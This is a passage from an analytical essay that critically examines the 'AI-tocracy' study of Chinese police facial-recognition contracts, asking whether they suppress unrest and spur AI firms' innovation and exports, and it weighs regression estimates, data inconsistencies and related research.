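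Mozur's example was Mr Jiang, a man of about 80 who had been petitioning for 60 years. On a recent trip to Beijing, he turned off his phone, left at night, paid cash for cars, and got off trains and buses early to avoid identity checks. Since then, police have come to his house whenever he turns off his phone. His case shows how closely police can follow someone they already know about. But the surveillance also involved phone records, train tickets and checkpoints, so some of the effect that *AI-tocracy* finds for facial recognition may come from other surveillance that police acquired at the same time.

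Deterrence is harder to establish. Surveillance can only deter people who know or suspect it is there, and Mozur said that many people in Inner Mongolia didn't realise how extensive it was until police used it to track down protesters. In that case, any deterrent effect would begin after the first crackdown. Arrest records would help to distinguish deterrence from interception. Detentions should rise before planned protests if police were stopping known organisers, but there should be fewer detentions if people were too afraid to protest.

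Unrest may also move elsewhere. If surveillance pushed a protest from one prefecture into the next, the study would record a fall in one and a rise in the other, even though the total had not changed. Comparing the two would overstate how well the technology worked. Protesters might also switch to smaller or online actions that GDELT does not record.

### Other evidence on surveillance and dissent

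At the CSIS event, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo questioned how much AI adds, since China's police were already capable before they had it. He also asked whether the mere presence of cameras deters people and how well police have connected the databases behind them. He recalled Mozur's reporting that police waved facial-recognition glasses at suspects as if the glasses revealed everything, though they could do little.

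If such bluffing were enough, buying cameras alone should reduce unrest, but the study finds no sign that it does. Triolo's question about databases is harder to answer from the study, because two prefectures with the same number of contracts may have very different systems. Mozur said there is little good data on how these systems work in practice.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in six countries, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found a similar gap, writing that systematic understanding of how authorities operate these technologies "remains limited". They used public documents and reporting to trace how governments designed, bought and oversaw each system. Their study can help explain how a system enables repression, but it doesn't measure whether unrest falls as a result.

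Evidence from other countries so far is mainly about who buys the technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. These imports coincide with broader declines in the quality of those countries' institutions. This supports the idea that governments turn to surveillance when they feel threatened, but it doesn't show that surveillance reduces unrest, since governments also buy things that don't work.

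In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that prediction has limits as a tool of control. A system that estimates who is a threat needs a threshold for acting on its estimates. Police miss real opponents if the threshold is high, but harass many innocent people and may provoke a backlash if it is low. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that more data or better engineering won't remove it.

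The problem is worst when real threats are rare. Suppose, as an illustration, that a city of one million people has 100 would-be protest organisers, and a system correctly flags 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 organisers and about 10,000 other people. Better software would wrongly flag fewer people, but Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people also adapt, by wearing masks, using coded language or moving to private chats. Local officials also have reasons to manipulate the figures that Beijing uses to judge them.

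The dilemma probably applies less to the watchlists Mozur described. Looking for 300 known faces is easier than predicting which of a million strangers will protest, and it should produce fewer false alarms. But a watchlist is less useful against people who have never protested before.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give the "White Paper" protests of November 2022 as an example. After nearly three years of strict covid controls, people across China demonstrated, many holding blank sheets of paper so that they displayed nothing forbidden. On December 7 the government announced its broadest easing of the rules. They see this as part of a cycle in which the state tightens control until it provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens it.

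Their article makes a conceptual argument and does not test whether surveillance reduces unrest. Extensive surveillance did not prevent the nationwide protests, but this doesn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, whose data end before 2022. A technology could reduce the unrest that follows a local shock by a quarter and still fail when people in many cities share the same grievance. The weather test provides little evidence about shared grievances, because it compares prefectures with one another, and the calendar-quarter fixed effects absorb any shock that hits all of them equally.

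## Whether police contracts make AI firms more innovative

Firms that win police contracts register more software than other firms, but this may be because police hire firms that are already strong. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), an earlier paper that uses the same firms and contracts, reports that firms with a government contract are on average more than four years older than firms without one and have over four times as much capital.

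In "AI-tocracy", Beraja and colleagues therefore compare each firm's output before and after its first government contract, using this equation:

$$y_{i,t} = \sum_T \beta_T D^T_{i,t} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the total number of software products that firm $i$ has registered by quarter $t$. $D^T_{i,t}$ equals one when the firm is $T$ quarters from its first contract, with $T$ negative before the contract. The other terms are quarter and firm fixed effects, firm characteristics and an error term. Each $\beta_T$ measures how far the firm's total has moved from what its own baseline and the industry's general growth would predict. "AI-tocracy" uses only first contracts because winning a second may depend on how well the first one went.

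"AI-tocracy" counts a contract as politically motivated if a public security agency issued it after a quarter in which the agency's prefecture had above-median unrest. Reported events are so rare in most prefectures that the threshold may be as low as a single event.

Two years after a police contract, firms have registered about 10.7 more products, with a standard error of 3.7. About 3.5 of these are for government customers, 5.1 are for commercial customers, and the rest are general software. Before the contract, future winners show no sign of registering products at a faster-growing rate than other firms.

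"AI-tocracy" describes the increase as 48.6 percent. The base appears to be the roughly 22 products that the average firm had registered before any contract. If so, the figure compares two years of extra output with a firm's whole earlier record, and doesn't mean that firms' rate of output rose by about half.

Because firms win their first contracts at different times, an event study can end up comparing later winners with early ones, which can distort the result. Giving firms without contracts much more weight in the comparison raises the estimate to 13.1. "AI-tocracy" also reports similar results after excluding contracts from a firm's home province, which makes a local boom a less likely explanation.

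### Police contracts compared with other government contracts

Any government contract might bring political connections or a better reputation. To separate these benefits from the effect of police work, Beraja and colleagues compare firms whose first contract came from the police with firms whose first came from another public body, such as a hospital or public bank. Both groups won their contracts in prefectures with above-median unrest.

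| Extra products after two years, police over non-police contracts | All software | Government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 9.8 (3.4) | 2.2 (1.3) | 5.5 (2.2) |
| Controls for contract value and firm size | 4.0 (3.8) | −0.1 (1.5) | 2.0 (1.6) |
| Weather-predicted unrest, no controls | 7.5 (1.9) | 2.4 (0.8) | 3.2 (1.0) |
| Weather-predicted unrest, with controls | 4.1 (1.7) | 1.5 (0.9) | 1.6 (0.6) |

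*Standard errors in brackets.*

Without controls, firms with non-police contracts gain only 0.8 products in two years, so nearly all of the increase looks specific to police contracts. With controls for contract value and firm size, the same firms gain 4.6 products, and the extra gain from a police contract falls to 4.0 and is no longer statistically significant.

The estimates based on weather-predicted unrest remain significant for total and commercial software. But this method only changes which prefectures count as having high unrest, so which firms win police contracts is still not random. With controls, the estimate for all software is almost the same as before, 4.1 instead of 4.0, but its standard error is less than half as large. The most reasonable reading is that police contracts add about four products over two years, up to two of them commercial, and that the evidence for any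 effect depends heavily on the weather model.

The authors reply that controlling for contract value removes part of what they want to measure. If police contracts help firms by paying them more, comparing contracts of equal value will miss that benefit. This is a fair point, but it changes the explanation, because if money produces the gain, a large enough hospital contract might help as much as a police contract.

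The reply also doesn't cover firm size, which can't be a result of the contract because the authors measure it beforehand. They combine contract value and firm size into one index, so the published estimates don't show which of the two accounts for the drop. Size could matter a lot. According to Beraja and colleagues' 2022 paper, the 174 firms that won their first contract from a non-police body had an average of $4.1 million in capital. The 919 firms that started with a police contract averaged $26.4 million, although a few very large firms probably raise that average.

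The comparison with controls also gives some reason to doubt that the two groups were on the same path before the contract. In the two years before it, the commercial output of future police contractors rose by about 0.9 products more than that of the other firms, assuming that "AI-tocracy" measures changes from just before the contract, as is usual. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, but it is nearly half the later gain of 2.0 products. It almost disappears in the version that uses weather-predicted unrest.

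### Government data as the explanation

Beraja and colleagues favor access to police data as the explanation, since street cameras record the same people many times from different angles. They quote the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm as saying in 2019 that the government was the biggest source of data for firms like his.

Their 2022 paper includes a simple model of how this could help commercial products:

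$$\frac{\Delta q_c}{\Delta d_g} = \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial d_g} + \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial d_p}\frac{\Delta d_p}{\Delta d_g} + \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial s}\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta d_g} + \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial n_c}\frac{\Delta n_c}{\Delta d_g}$$

The left side is the change in commercial software, $q_c$, for each additional unit of government data, $d_g$. $F_c$ relates a firm's inputs to its commercial output. The first term on the right is the direct benefit of reusing police data, or an algorithm trained on them, in a commercial product. The second is negative if the firm then uses less private data, $d_p$. The third is the effect of other things the firm can share between products, $s$, such as better tools for storing data. The fourth is negative if the police project takes engineers and equipment, $n_c$, away from commercial work. The overall effect could therefore be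 positive, negative or zero.

To estimate how police contracts affect innovation, "AI-tocracy" compares only firms whose first contract came from the police. It calls a contract "data-rich" if the prefecture had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per resident when it signed, and "data-scarce" otherwise. Both kinds of contract bring money and connections from the police, so a difference in innovation between the two groups of firms is more likely to come from data.

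Firms with data-scarce contracts registered about 5.8 more commercial products over three years. Firms with data-rich contracts registered a further 1.9, which "AI-tocracy" equates to 20.2 percent of their earlier output. They also registered 2.9 more government products than the data-scarce group. By these figures, the additional data account for about a quarter of the commercial gain after a data-rich contract (a calculation not in the paper). The rest could come from the smaller amount of data in a data-scarce contract, or from money, experience and reputation.

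In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, Bombardini (2021) credited this work and "AI-tocracy" together as the first to show that government purchases of AI have important effects on its commercial development.

There is some further evidence that data matter. More firms bid for data-rich contracts, and they bid lower prices, as they would if they expected a benefit beyond the payment. The estimate also changes little with controls for local wealth, contract value and the kind of work required. But *AI-tocracy* infers access to data from the number of cameras, without observing how much footage a firm received or whether it could keep the footage or the trained algorithm afterwards. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang said that firms could apply the same algorithm to government and commercial products, and called this explanation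 "our speculation".

One of the checks against selection also rests on inconsistent figures. "AI-tocracy" argues that firm strength can't explain the result, because police contractors have more capital than non-police contractors, while firms with data-rich contracts have less than firms with data-scarce ones. A footnote gives average capital of $13 million for data-rich firms and $61 million for data-scarce firms, but the paper's main table gives $35.3 million and $19.9 million. If the table is right, police contractors and data-rich firms both have more capital than the firms they are compared with, and this argument fails. The paper's other controls for firm strength don't depend on it.

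### What counts as innovation

All these results count registered software, most of which the authors regard as "micro-inventions". A shop's attendance system and a much better face-matching algorithm each count as one product. The results are similar when the authors count only new products and major upgrades, so firms aren't just registering minor updates. The results also hold for software that recognises faces in video, which is harder than matching still photographs.

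A firm may also register software some time after developing it. In the 2022 paper, the increase begins in the same half-year as the contract. Some firms may have finished products quickly for their new customer, but others may have registered software they already had and could now sell. The growing gap over the next three years is better evidence of new development.

Beraja and colleagues cite a 2020 ranking by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which Chinese firms made the four most accurate facial-recognition algorithms. The ranking shows that the industry was technically advanced, but not that police contracts made it so. Comparing the accuracy of each firm's algorithm before and after its first police contract would test this more directly than counting products.

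### Exports

Beraja and colleagues use exports as another sign of quality, since a firm usually has to be competitive to sell abroad. Among firms that won their first contract in a prefecture with high unrest, those hired by the police were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than those hired by other public bodies. "AI-tocracy" describes this as a tripling of the likelihood.

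The evidence that these contracts increase exports is thin. The data include 176 export deals, and only 1 percent of firms with a politically motivated contract ever exported. Since 1,095 firms won police contracts of any kind, that 1 percent is at most about a dozen firms (a calculation not in the paper). An increase of more than three percentage points can't describe the average firm if only 1 percent exported. The regression probably produces this figure because it gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so a few large groups could account for most of the result.

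A later trade study by Beraja and colleagues suggests another reason for caution. They compiled data on 1,636 surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021, mainly from company announcements and news reports. China had 250 export deals and the United States 215. Of the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

Relative to its exports of other advanced technologies, China was also about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. US exports showed no such difference. A Chinese firm might therefore start exporting because it has experience with the kind of system that foreign police want, even if its technology is no better than its competitors'.

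The trade study attributes China's strength in this market partly to demand at home. Chinese police gave firms a large domestic market in which to develop products that they could later sell abroad. But the study also mentions subsidies, industrial policy and programmes to train and recruit AI specialists, and the trade figures alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

### Effects on other firms

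Contracts could help the firms that win them without increasing innovation overall, for instance if those firms hired engineers away from competitors. Beraja and colleagues look for offsetting losses among three groups of firms that never won a contract.

| Firms without contracts | All software after two years | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Based where unrest occurred | 24.0 (10.1) | 9.8 (4.7) |
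| Based near a contract winner | 0.0 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Sharing a parent company with a winner | −0.5 (0.4) | 1.4 (0.3) |

*Standard errors in brackets.*

"AI-tocracy" finds no evidence that other firms are harmed and some evidence that they benefit. But the large gain in the first group is hard to explain as a benefit from police contracts, because these firms won no contracts yet gained more than twice as much as the winners. The police also usually hire firms from elsewhere, so knowledge should spread to firms near the winners' offices, not to those near the unrest. But firms based near the winners gained nothing.

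Local growth is a more plausible explanation. A fast-growing city might have more land disputes, more journalists and more software companies, so unrest and AI development can rise together without a contract to connect them. This doesn't overturn the main result, which holds when contracts from a firm's home province are excluded.

The third group's results are also less encouraging than they look, because commercial software rose by 1.4 products but total software didn't rise. General software must therefore have fallen by about 1.8 products (again, this figure isn't in the paper). Firms may have aimed more of their products at businesses without making more products overall.

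The near-zero result for the winners' neighbours is precise enough to be good evidence against large local losses. But a firm that lost a contract could be based anywhere in China. The procurement database names losing bidders for some contracts, so the authors could follow those firms to check for losses elsewhere. Comparing winners with losing bidders would also help with the selection problem, because both groups wanted the same contract. The authors acknowledge that they can't tell whether growth in facial recognition drew resources away from other kinds of AI.

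### What the political motive adds

Beraja and colleagues also compare police contracts signed after high unrest with those signed after low unrest, to test whether politically sensitive work distracts firms from commercial products. They find no sign that it does. If anything, contracts signed after high unrest led to slightly more commercial software.

This supports the claim that repression and commercial innovation can coexist. But it also means a police contract has much the same effect on a firm whether or not it follows unrest. The political motive matters mainly because it leads police to buy more. By the earlier rough conversion, that extra buying is only about 5 percent of the total, so most of the software that followed police contracts would probably have appeared without the unrest.

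Police contracts also seem to explain a limited share of the industry's output. If each of the 1,095 winners gained 10.7 products, the total would be about 11,700. The industry registered roughly 136,000 products, judging by the paper's summary table, so the contracts would account for about 9 percent (neither total is in the paper). The estimate excludes any gains after the first two years or from later contracts.

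However, police in places with little unrest may also buy surveillance for a political purpose, to prevent future protests. If many purchases in these places were made for this reason, the 5 percent figure would understate how much repression contributed to the industry's growth.

### Whether the link applies to newer AI

The study's contract records end in 2019. China's best-known AI developers now build large language models, which are trained mainly on text and computer code. The two groups of firms overlap somewhat, since the study includes the AI unit of Baidu, which makes language models. But an average across thousands of facial-recognition firms is weak evidence of what made the leading language models possible.

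The economic model in Beraja and colleagues' 2022 paper gives a reason to expect police data to matter less for language models. In that model, government data help most when firms can't get anything similar elsewhere, and the benefit can disappear if private data are a close substitute. Few private companies could match the police's footage of faces, but a language-model developer can gather much of its text from the web. Police files might help the developer build a better tool for detectives, but it is less clear that they would improve a general chatbot or a coding assistant.

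Contract money could still matter, because a police force that buys a language model helps pay for its development. How much it matters depends on how large these sales are compared with private investment and other revenue. Any test would have to separate the effect of police purchases from that of the broader subsidies AI firms receive.

Researchers could run the same kind of event study on language-model developers, comparing the quality of each developer's models before and after its first police contract. If the leading developers had built competitive models before they sold anything to the police, state demand for surveillance would be a poor explanation for their success.
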